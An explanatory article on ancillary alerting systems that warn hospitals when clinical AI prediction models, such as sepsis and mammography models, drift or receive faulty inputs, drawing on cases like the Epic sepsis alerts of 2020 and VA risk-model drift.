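# Ancillary alerting systems that warn when a clinical AI model can no longer be relied on

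## What is an ancillary alerting system, and why might a clinical AI model need one?

An ancillary alerting system is software that monitors a clinical AI model and warns people when they should stop relying on it. Hospitals use such models to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), read scans and advise on treatment. Before a hospital relies on a model, someone has usually shown that it performs acceptably for certain patients, in a certain setting, with data recorded in a certain way. When the patients change or a laboratory introduces a new blood test, those results are no longer a good guide to the model's performance, but the model keeps producing scores as before. The alerting system is meant to detect such changes.

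### The Epic sepsis model in spring 2020

A well-documented case comes from the first months of COVID-19. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, also supplies a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing such tools at the University of Michigan's hospitals, explained in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

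*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the sepsis model's alerts in four health systems. It aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning (days from first COVID-19 case) | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
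| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had 35% fewer patients three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it. They still received 43% more sepsis alerts a day.

Patients with COVID-19 triggered the model's alerts because the link between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. Before the pandemic, fever in an inpatient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. In April 2020 it was often a sign of the new virus, but a model that had learned the old relationship still treated fever as evidence of sepsis.

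The letter calls the alerts spurious. Wong and colleagues are more careful, because they counted alerts without checking which patients had sepsis. The patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average than those awaiting elective surgery, and sicker patients ought to trigger more alerts. If the hospitals had lost only low-risk patients who would never have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, or about 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from new, sicker patients or from the model misclassifying patients, and a count of alerts cannot distinguish between the two. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection.

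Nurses noticed the problem first and told the hospital that the alerts had reached a level that "felt untenable", as Singh put it to the University of Michigan. The university switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. (Wong and colleagues write that it paused them; Finlayson and colleagues write that the governing committee decommissioned the model.) Neither account mentions an automated check. Yet a program that only divided alerts by inpatients would have shown a rise a week earlier, when the share across the 24 hospitals was 15% instead of the usual 9%. The signal would have been noisier at a single hospital, and the smaller hospitals in the study varied a good deal.

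A week's head start is a modest gain. The stronger reason for a second system is that it could catch failures staff wouldn't notice. Nurses noticed this one because the extra alerts interrupted them. If the model had instead scored septic patients too low, there would have been fewer alerts and nobody would have had cause to complain.

### The basic concepts

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice, such as the sepsis alert. The alert relies on a prediction model, which turns data from the patient's record into a probability. The threshold that triggers the alert is chosen separately, and a low threshold produces many false alerts even when the model is working perfectly. If Epic's score is a true percentage, about 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A single false alert is therefore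 not evidence that the model has broken.

Checking whether a model can still be relied on requires labels, which are the true outcomes against which its predictions are compared. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* used a published definition, Sepsis-3, to label 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays as sepsis. A prediction about the next six hours cannot be labeled until those hours have passed, and for many predictions the wait is months.

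Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. The model in that evaluation had an AUC of 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had an 86% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. A model can rank patients well and still give alerts that are usually wrong. Because only 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, the model produced six false alerts for every true one at the threshold the researchers chose.

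Epic's model was later found to have trouble distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. When researchers tested it using only data from before patients with sepsis had received medical tests or treatment, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model had probably been picking up on what doctors did once they suspected sepsis. An ancillary system that compares this month with last month would have missed this problem because nothing had changed. Such systems need a model that somebody has already shown to work.

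A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, which upset the calibration of models that predict heart disease. If a model learned from untreated patients and statins then cut everyone's risk by a third, patients whom the model puts at 15% would have a true risk of 10%. The ranking of patients would stay the same, so discrimination would still look fine, but a doctor who treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk would treat too many.

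Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. For example, COVID-19 brought hospitals a kind of patient absent from earlier records. Finlayson and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for mismatches that make the model perform worse. The distinction matters because some shifts do no harm, so detecting a shift does not by itself show that the model's predictions are wrong.

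Performance drift is a decline in a model's accuracy over time. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) measured it in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration runs on more than 5 million patients to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They applied the model's fixed formula to each year's records and looked at the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Of those scored in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. They estimate that this change added 18,288 false positives.

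Their yearly figures also show where the drop came from. The model had hardly become worse at finding the right people: in both years the top tenth contained about 48% of all the patients who were later hospitalised or died. But the outcome itself had become rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. A model that always flags a tenth of patients, and catches a constant share of a shrinking group, must be wrong more often when it flags someone:

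share of flags that are correct = (share of cases caught × frequency of the outcome) ÷ share of patients flagged

That gives 0.48 × 0.038 ÷ 0.10, or about 18%, for 2016 and 0.48 × 0.030 ÷ 0.10, or about 14%, for 2020. Kolla and colleagues link the drift particularly to the pandemic. But the pandemic can hardly explain all of it, because the largest single change in their figures is between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and the 90 days after the December 2019 scores were nearly over when COVID-19 began to disrupt American hospitals.

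### Two kinds of alert

The primary system is the clinical AI model together with its display or alert. Its conditions for use are the patients, data, setting and practice under which it has been shown to perform acceptably. An ancillary alerting system is a second system that warns when those conditions no longer hold. It can do so in two ways.

A case-level alert concerns the model's output for one patient and usually goes to the clinician. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes such a check for software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Five independent submodels assess the same scan, and the system measures how closely they agree with the primary model. If agreement is poor, the radiologist has a reason to look again. The institute warns that without such a mechanism, clinicians have to work out on their own which outputs are reliable.

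A system-level alert concerns the model's behaviour over many patients. It usually goes to the developer or to the model manager, the hospital staff member or team responsible for keeping a deployed model working. In Michigan in 2020, such an alert might have warned that the share of inpatients with a sepsis alert had risen by half within a few weeks. A case-level alert would have been a note beside an individual score that the patient had tested positive for a disease that did not exist when the model was built.

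A hospital could want to check both individual cases and monthly averages, because one very unusual patient will not noticeably change an average, and an error of two percentage points spread over thousands of patients can't be detected in any single case.

Few hospitals seem to have much of either. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* monitored their models by ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a large academic centre recalled that some five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that the first fix was to check each model at least once a year. With yearly checks, the alerts of April 2020 could have gone unexamined until the following spring. Interviews at a sample of hospitals can show that this gap exists, but not how widespread it is.

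### Where the idea comes from

Proposals to monitor clinical software after installation predate current AI. In a 1997 paper, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the US professional body for people who work with health data, and five other organisations recommended that the amount of monitoring and regulation depend on the risk a system posed. AMIA's *Adaptive CDS Background* traces the association's later work to that paper.

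The later work culminated in a position paper by Petersen, Smith and colleagues (2021), *Recommendations for the Safe, Effective Use of Adaptive CDS*. Adaptive decision support learns from new data and changes its recommendations over time, whereas static decision support always gives the same output for the same input. AMIA's summary of the paper, *Nation’s health and bioinformatics experts establish policy agenda for ‘Adaptive CDS’*, lists its recommendations. Developers should disclose how and on whom they trained a model, and state its proper use in a standard form, much as a drug label gives indications, contraindications and warnings. Hospitals should set up bodies to govern AI, with further oversight across institutions. The paper also called for common policies on testing and maintaining these systems where they are used. It drew attention to models that hospitals build for themselves,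 which probably fall under no federal regulator and may go unmonitored unless the hospital monitors them.

The focus on adaptive systems now looks too narrow, because static models can also need monitoring. The veterans' model used a fixed formula, and its flags still became less reliable as conditions changed.

*Toward a responsible future* (Labkoff, Oladimeji and colleagues, 2024), published in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, covers all kinds of AI-based decision support. Its recommendations came out of four webinars and a two-day workshop with more than 200 clinicians, developers, regulators, patients and others, followed by four months of work towards a consensus. The recommendations include surprisingly little about alerts. The paper lists, among other problems, a lack of real-time monitoring and reporting that could support "alerts around potential safety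 issues". To address this, it proposes a national clearinghouse where people would report harm or unexpected events. It compares the clearinghouse to MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's reporting programme for drugs and devices, which emails safety alerts to subscribers.

They also recommend that every system carry a label stating its best use, its training data and known biases, its limitations and warnings, and the training its users need. They want certification to expire after a set time. They say developers should revalidate a system after any update to its software or training data, and regularly review and recalibrate systems that modify themselves.

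Labkoff and colleagues do not describe software that would tell a clinician, during a patient's care, that the model is outside its limits. Clinicians have to remember a label at the right moment, and problems are reported to a clearinghouse only after somebody has recognised them. Michigan was in roughly this position when it depended on its nurses. An ancillary system can be understood as a label that a computer checks against each patient and each week's data. This is a natural extension of the recommendations, but the consensus group did not propose it, and expert consensus would in any case be evidence of what experts think sensible, not of what works.

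AMIA has since come closer with its *Proposed Policy Positions* on human oversight, which describe a "learning loop" where named people monitor a model after deployment, detect drift and take responsibility for updates. The association argues that having a clinician check each output is too weak a safeguard, because the clinician has so little information during a single encounter. It also wants people, and not only a second AI, to review a system's explanations and documentation. An ancillary system that met this standard would inform the people in charge of a model but could not replace them.

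"Ancillary alerting" is not an established product category, and a hospital searching for that term would find little. The function exists under other names. The Royal College of Radiologists in Britain has issued guidance on "post-deployment monitoring" of imaging AI, the Norwegian Directorate of Health writes of monitoring for "model drift", and *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) refers to detecting shifts in data. Methods that mark individual predictions as doubtful are often called uncertainty flagging. A buyer has to ask what a given product measures and whom it alerts, because these labels can refer to different functions. A tool sold as drift detection may check only incoming data and not whether predictions were right, while an uncertainty flag may work patient by patient without recording the trend.

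## How does it differ from the decision support it watches?

Unlike a sepsis alert, which is about a patient, an ancillary alert is about the sepsis model, so a nurse who reads one learns nothing new about whether the patient is ill. Most of the other differences follow from this.

| | Primary system | Ancillary system: case-level alert | Ancillary system: system-level alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the message | The patient's condition | The model's output for this patient | The model's behaviour over many patients |
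| Evidence | The patient's record or scan | How familiar the case is, or whether other models agree | Trends in inputs and outputs, and later in labels |
| Recipient | Nurse or doctor | Nurse or doctor | Model manager or developer |
| Time available | Minutes to hours | Until the clinician acts on the output | Days to weeks |
| Cost of a miss | A sick patient waits for treatment | A clinician trusts a wrong output | Errors continue for many patients |
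| Cost of a false alarm | Needless tests or antibiotics | A clinician disregards a correct output | Wasted staff time, or the loss of a working model |
| Action | Examine, test, treat | Judge the patient without the output | Find the cause, then repair, retrain or suspend |

When an ancillary system misses a problem, the hospital is about as well off as it would have been without the system, unless staff have come to assume that no warning means the clinical model is reliable. A false alarm can do new harm. If a mistaken warning leads a nurse to disregard a correct sepsis alert, the patient waits for antibiotics just as if the sepsis model had missed the case.

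### One patient, two systems

Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health use a sepsis model called COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how they use it in enough detail to follow an imaginary patient through the process.

Suppose a man of 80 arrives with a fever and low blood pressure. Every hour the software uses his vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other illnesses to calculate his risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. If the score is above the threshold, an alert with the main reasons for the score appears when his nurse opens his chart. She can reply that she suspects no infection, that treatment has already started, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. If she chooses to notify a doctor, the alert won't reappear for 12 hours.

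The nurse's reply to the alert is associated with a large difference in how soon the patient gets antibiotics. For an 80-year-old man with a particular medical history, Boussina and colleagues estimate 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse notifies a doctor and 14.5 hours if she suspects no infection. Some of that gap probably exists because nurses correctly judged who was really ill. Earlier work found that only about 20% of alerts were correct at a threshold that catches 80% of sepsis cases.

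Suppose somebody mistyped one of the man's laboratory results, or his results form a combination unlike anything in the training data. COMPOSER has a built-in check that labels such cases "indeterminate". He may or may not have sepsis, and the staff have to assess him without the model. They need to know about the label to do this, because if an indeterminate result only suppresses the sepsis alert, the nurse cannot distinguish it from a low score.

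The man's results also feed into a dashboard, which tracks the median of every input and compares it with limits taken from the training data. One mistyped result would hardly move a median, but a change in the unit the laboratory reports would make it jump, and the people responsible for the model could notice without waiting for a nurse to complain. The San Diego team also conducts a biweekly review of the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches) and the share of its alerts that are correct. The team plans to retrain the model if performance falls below set limits, which had not happened when the study appeared.

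The man's case cannot be included in those performance figures straight away, because the study's definition of sepsis requires at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. The nurse has to decide long before then. The departments averaged 235 sepsis alerts a month, so a fault that took two weeks to find would affect about 110 alerts. That may be tolerable for a gradual decline in performance but not for a broken data feed.

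### What clinicians and developers need to know

A nurse needs to know whether to discount the model's current output, but the reason will rarely change what she does next. A developer needs to know what changed, when it changed and for which patients, because the repair depends on those details.

The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model whose accuracy dropped suddenly. Researchers traced the drop to a switch in data management software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded identical clinical measurements slightly differently, which destroyed relationships that the model relied on. The researchers fixed the problem by modifying the data input. The date of the drop was valuable evidence for them, but it would have been of little use to a doctor treating a patient. A message only to distrust the model would have been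 equally unhelpful to the developer.

Clinicians and developers also care about different errors. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model specified to predict blood pressure to within 5 mmHg in 95% of cases. One prediction in 20 will miss by more than that even when nothing has gone wrong. Such an error matters greatly to the clinician treating that patient, but the developer has nothing to repair. The developer needs an alarm when errors exceed the expected level for a sustained period.

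Even a good alarm only starts an investigation. Feng and colleagues expect developers, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to look for the cause together. For example, if the hospital has adopted a new guideline for treating low blood pressure, the clinicians may be the only ones who know that it could explain a drop in the model's performance.

Some systems monitor only the model's performance. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center devised one that compares predictions with outcomes as these become available and alerts health IT teams when performance deteriorates. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) describes a dashboard that also covers the steps between a model's output and the patient's outcome, because an accurate prediction helps only if the care team acts on it.

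### Why a confidence score is not an ancillary alert

A risk score estimates how likely the patient is to have the outcome, not how reliable the model is, so a well-calibrated model can give a score of 50% and be working correctly. Some models also produce a separate confidence figure, but it usually comes from the same parameters and inputs as the prediction, so whatever makes the prediction wrong can make the confidence figure wrong too.

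A made-up model with a single input shows how badly this can go. Suppose it calculates the log-odds of sepsis from temperature in degrees Celsius:

log-odds = −4 + 1.5 × (temperature − 37)

A patient at 39°C has log-odds of −1, which is a risk of about 27%. If the data feed switches to Fahrenheit, a healthy patient at 98.6°F appears to be 61.6 degrees above normal, so the log-odds rise to 88.4 and the model gives a risk of almost 100%. The invalid input makes the model's prediction more certain, but a separate check that used only the normal range of human temperatures would catch the error immediately.

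*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that handles uncertain diagnoses and unfamiliar cases separately. When a risk score falls in a range where few alerts prove correct, a language model evaluates other possible diagnoses, such as heart failure or a pulmonary embolism. When a case is unlike the training data, the system rejects it. More information about the patient can settle an uncertain diagnosis, but it does not make the case more like the training data.

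A confidence score can be a useful input to an ancillary system. Someone first has to show that low confidence predicts errors at the hospital using it, and then decide who should receive a warning and at what level.

### What hospitals learned from monitoring rule-based alerts

Hospitals faced a version of this problem long before they used machine-learning models. Much decision support consists of rules written by people, such as "if a patient has taken this drug for a year without a thyroid test, suggest one". These rules can malfunction, and hospitals have usually detected this by counting how often each one fires.

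*Monitoring the Monitor* (1993) describes an early ancillary system at Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York. The system counted the messages that each rule produced each day and alerted an administrator when the count was unusual for that rule. Two malfunctions occurred during an 85-day study of 12 rules. The system detected one that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the administrator spotted the other while reading the system's daily report. The system also raised eight false alarms.

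In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts each rule would normally have produced and compared that with the actual number.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still used 40 | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years |
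| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade introduced a bug | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | An external drug classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

These are counts of alerts, and one patient could account for several. Users reported the extra alerts almost at once, probably because errors such as recommending a mammogram for a two-month-old boy were obvious, but nobody reported the missing ones. Wright discovered the amiodarone fault by chance while demonstrating the system to other researchers, and his team found the lead-test fault only because they then went through graphs of all 201 active alerts.

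Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical IT. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only six from reviewing performance reports. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so the survey cannot be used to estimate a national rate, but it suggests that Boston was not unusual.

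Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, also looked for malfunctions at a hospital in Oregon that used Epic's record system. An expert inspected five years of firing history for 226 rules and picked out 21 that looked odd. Four were malfunctions that neither analysts nor users had noticed. Eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not classify the other nine.

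They also tried control charts, which flag a count that strays too far from its historical average. The charts caught 18 of the 19 oddities they could be applied to, a sensitivity of 95%. Of the 62 rules the charts flagged, the expert had picked out 29%. Both percentages measure agreement with the expert's visual judgment. At most four of the 62 rules had a confirmed malfunction, although the team did not investigate the 44 that had looked normal to the expert.

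Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six more elaborate statistical methods in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*. All six could identify known malfunctions, according to the summary in *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*. Finding a known fault is easier than finding a new one among hundreds of rules without raising too many false alarms.

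Much of this also applies to learned models. The switch from CareVue to MetaVision was essentially the amiodarone problem again. The hospital began recording data differently, and the software that depended on the data was not updated. But a rule that cannot find its drug code stops firing, while a learned model with a missing input may substitute a typical value and keep producing plausible scores.

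A more basic limitation of counting alerts is that the number may stay the same while a learned model's alerts go to the wrong people. The veterans' model always flags a tenth of patients, so a count of flags could never have shown that fewer of them were correct. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as a system failing to work as designed or expected. When a rule malfunctions, an analyst can read its logic and find the faulty line. A learned model may have no faulty line to find, because it can run exactly as designed and still become wrong when patients or treatments change.

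### Three places to put the monitor

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model with a built-in check for unfamiliar cases. The developer has the training data, so the check can compare each new patient with the patients the model learned from, and it can withhold a score before anyone sees it. But a hospital can't add such a check to a closed model, a commercial product whose training data, parameters and intermediate outputs it can't inspect. A built-in check may also stop working when the model's software stops. The San Diego team evidently didn't consider the built-in check sufficient, since they added the dashboard and the biweekly reviews.

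A hospital can run a monitor outside the model, even if the model is closed, because the monitor needs only the inputs and the final outputs. One example is the five-model check on brain scans described earlier, the Ensembled Monitoring Model of Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), from *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. The hospital controls the monitor and knows about local events, such as a new scanner or a change in treatment.

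The weakness of these monitors is the work they require. Fang and colleagues trained their five models on up to 18,370 labelled scans and saw the benefit level off only after about 10,000, which is a lot of labelling for a small hospital to do for each product. Running a monitor also takes staff indefinitely. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* gives the example of UW Health, which used dashboards and weekly reviews. It warns that if a hospital treats monitoring as general IT overhead, nobody may ask whether existing staff can do it without neglecting other work. Feng and colleagues want hospitals to set up dedicated monitoring units. But in a national sample cited by *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58% of US hospitals did any monitoring after installing AI in 2024, and most of those had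 no continuous drift detection.

A vendor or a third party can run the alerting system as a service. A vendor can see inside its own model, compare many hospitals and fix the problems it finds, but it also has an obvious reason to conclude that its product is fine. One participant in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* did not want vendors to "mark their own homework", and most of those interviewed thought that vendors and hospitals should share responsibility. A vendor may also be preoccupied with its next version, so *AEGIS*, a monitoring design for manufacturers, separates the decision to release a new version from the check on the version already in use. In a test on sepsis data, AEGIS raised an alarm about the old version in the same round that the new version passed every check.

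A third party has no stake in the model and can save each hospital the cost of building its own monitor. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a third-party monitoring service at two NHS trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. The X-rays stayed within each trust, and only aggregated results went to a central dashboard. The researchers concluded that the service was feasible, but some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. A third party that is independent of the model's vendor may still have an interest in showing that its own monitoring works.

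A hospital should probably combine these arrangements if it can afford to, but it then has to decide who monitors what. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that providers and hospitals divide the monitoring duties explicitly when they arrange the purchase.

### When the monitor fails alongside the model

A monitor is useful only to the extent that it is right when the model is wrong. If both use the same data feed, a fault in the feed can cause errors in both. If both were trained on the same patient records, both may fail to recognise a disease that was missing from those records.

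The brain-scan study shows how hard it is to keep a monitor from failing on the same cases as the model it watches. The commercial model was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans, and on 138 of those, all five monitoring models gave the same wrong answer. Fang and colleagues describe this as a small percentage of cases. It is about 5% of all scans, but 23% of the commercial model's errors. The monitor could not have caught those errors at any threshold.

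All five models were wrong on the same scan in at least 138 cases. If each had been wrong on a fifth of scans, about as often as the commercial model, and their mistakes had been unrelated, the chance of all five being wrong on the same scan would have been 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. That would be roughly one scan in the whole study. The five had different designs, but a very faint bleed is hard for any model to detect, and all of them can misread a calcification that resembles blood.

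Evidence that is more independent usually takes longer to arrive. A radiologist's own reading or a later scan could expose an error that all six models share, but not at the moment the commercial model gives its answer. A hospital therefore has reason to keep checking samples of cases against such evidence even if it has an automated monitor.

People can also undermine independence. Wright and colleagues recommend that a rule be tested by someone other than the person who wrote it. Whoever accidentally added a smoking condition to the lead-test rule probably meant to edit a different rule, and would have tested that one instead.

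The monitor also needs checking. When Wright's team tried to reconstruct the history of the lead-test rule, the manual change log contained no edits since 2006 and the automatic audit log was also faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes. In the NHS study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one trust's data too late, so they could report on inputs and model outputs only for the other trust.

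When a monitor sends no alerts, all may be well or the monitor may have stopped working. A hospital can test the monitor by occasionally giving it a known fault, such as a batch of old records with temperatures in the wrong unit, and checking that the alert reaches the person meant to receive it.

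## Which deviations should it watch for?

An ancillary system can check only the conditions that someone has listed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* offers a checklist of 14 questions for this purpose. Three are about technology, such as whether the hospital has new measuring devices or new record software. Six are about patients and setting, including new treatments, the time of year and new diseases. The other five are about behaviour, such as whether new payment rules have changed how doctors code diagnoses.

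Under each question, the checklist gives tasks to clinicians and to the committee that governs AI in the hospital. When the record software changes, the committee should review how each variable maps to the new system, and clinicians should report models whose output seems different for some group of patients. When experts redefine sepsis, the AI committee should recheck the model with the hospital's sepsis committee. Many of these tasks depend on people telling each other about changes. This can give earlier warning than a statistical monitor, because a hospital usually knows the date of a software upgrade well in advance and a monitor can detect it only afterwards. The checklist is expert advice, and the letter gives no evidence that hospitals using it catch more failures.

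Statisticians divide the problem differently. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. If X stands for a patient's data and y for the outcome, they distinguish:

- covariate drift, a change in P(X), as when older patients arrive or a scanner produces brighter images
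- target drift, a change in P(y), as when the outcome becomes rarer
- concept drift, a change in P(y|X), the probability of the outcome given the data, as when fever stopped being a good sign of bacterial sepsis in 2020

Any of these can reduce accuracy, so a drop in accuracy does not identify which one has occurred. A pandemic can cause all three at once. For an alert, the practical cause matters more than which of the three has occurred, because the cause determines who can fix the problem. The table below lists deviations by cause. Its timings are rough because a large change is easier to detect than a small one.

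| Deviation | Earliest signal | How soon | Who should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or missing inputs | Empty, old or impossible values | Minutes | Clinician for one patient, model manager for many |
| New model or software version | New version number, or new scores for old test cases | Same day | Model manager and developer, then clinicians |
| Patient outside the intended population | Age, ward or diagnosis breaks a rule | Before the score appears | Clinician |
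| New setting or purpose | Scores from a clinic that is not on the approved list | Same day for a setting, perhaps never for a purpose | Model manager, and clinicians in the new setting |
| Change in treatment, testing or coding | Notice from the department, or a jump in one input | In advance, or within days or weeks | Model manager and developer |
| Change in patient mix | Different proportions of ages, diagnoses or referrals | Weeks | Model manager |
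| Change in outcome frequency | Predicted and observed totals diverge | Days to months, once labels arrive | Developer |
| Worse performance in one subgroup | Accuracy or calibration calculated for each group | Months to years | Developer and AI committee, and clinicians if it affects care |

### Broken or missing inputs

Data that a model had in research files are often missing when it runs in a live hospital system. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a Danish model for patients with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. On deployment, the team found that key variables among the model's 84 were missing unexpectedly often. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that ran for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit without its results being shown to clinicians. Some of the model's requests for data failed intermittently.

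A missing value is most dangerous when software replaces it with a plausible one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a commercial model that scored every adult inpatient in an American hospital system every 15 minutes. If the record had no value for oxygen delivery, the software assumed that the patient was breathing room air. That is probably right for most patients, but if the oxygen data stopped arriving, patients on ventilators would also appear to be breathing room air. To catch this, an ancillary system would have to check the field before the software filled it in.

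Software can detect a missing or impossible value as soon as it tries to calculate a score. A nurse needs to know when a patient's score lacks a recent blood pressure. But if blood pressures stop arriving from a whole ward, the model manager needs to know, and sending 30 warnings to nurses would not help anyone find the fault.

Input data can be faulty even when no values are missing. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports that variables in old records and the live system had different distributions even after careful matching. A hospital can look for such differences from the first day by comparing live inputs with the training data.

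### New software versions

A software update elsewhere in the hospital can change a model's results even though the model stays the same. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a retrospective evaluation of an AI system for breast screening. After an update to the mammography machine's software, the system's recall rate (the share of women it would call back for more tests) tripled.

An update to the model itself can improve results on average but make them worse for some patients. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography model, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. Of the 737 cancers found by screening, the old version gave 642 the top score and the new version gave 689. With the update, 58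 of these cancers rose to the top score and 11 fell from it. Among 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, 23 rose to the top score and 24 fell from it.

A monitor that only counted top scores would have shown little change after this update, because the share of examinations with a top score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The hospital has to record the version number and rerun old cases whose outcomes it knows. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check for PACS-AI, an open-source system for running imaging models inside a hospital. The team found that different versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. They now supply ten benchmark examinations with each model so that a hospital can confirm that its copy gives the expected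 results. Ten cases are enough to expose a faulty installation but too few to reliably detect a rare loss like the one in Norway. Even if all ten were cancers, the chance of including one of the 11 that lost their top score would be only about 14%.

Clinicians also need to know when a model has been updated, because a score of 10 may no longer mean quite what it did. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes an American surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent updates and asks users to report concerns. A hospital that uses a model hosted on a vendor's server may get no notice of updates, which is a particular problem with language models.

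### Patients and places outside the intended use

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville built a model from its own patients' records to predict suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it gives a risk estimate when a patient arrives for a hospital stay or an outpatient visit. Davis, Walsh and Matheny took the predictions it had made in live use from December 2019 to January 2022 and compared them with what happened to the patients. Their measure was the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one who has the outcome:

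number needed to screen = 1 ÷ share of flagged patients who have the outcome

During the first year the monthly figure had a median of 19, so about 5% of flags were correct. In February 2021 it rose abruptly to a median of 136, with fewer than 1% of flags correct, after Vanderbilt started using the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original population the median was 22, so the model's performance had barely changed for the patients it was meant for.

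These figures also imply that most of the flags came from the new patients. If one flag in 22 was correct in the original population and one in 136 was correct overall, the original population supplied at most about 16% (22/136) of the flags, even if every other flag was wrong. A developer who had only the overall figure might have retrained the model unnecessarily.

Davis and colleagues do not conclude that the expansion was a mistake. Assessing 136 people to find one at risk may be worthwhile if the assessment is a short conversation, but less so if it takes a psychiatrist an hour. The clinics that joined later needed to know that the earlier figure of 19 did not apply to them. An ancillary system could have warned them on the first day by checking each clinic against a list of approved ones, whereas calculating the number needed to screen requires at least 30 days of follow-up.

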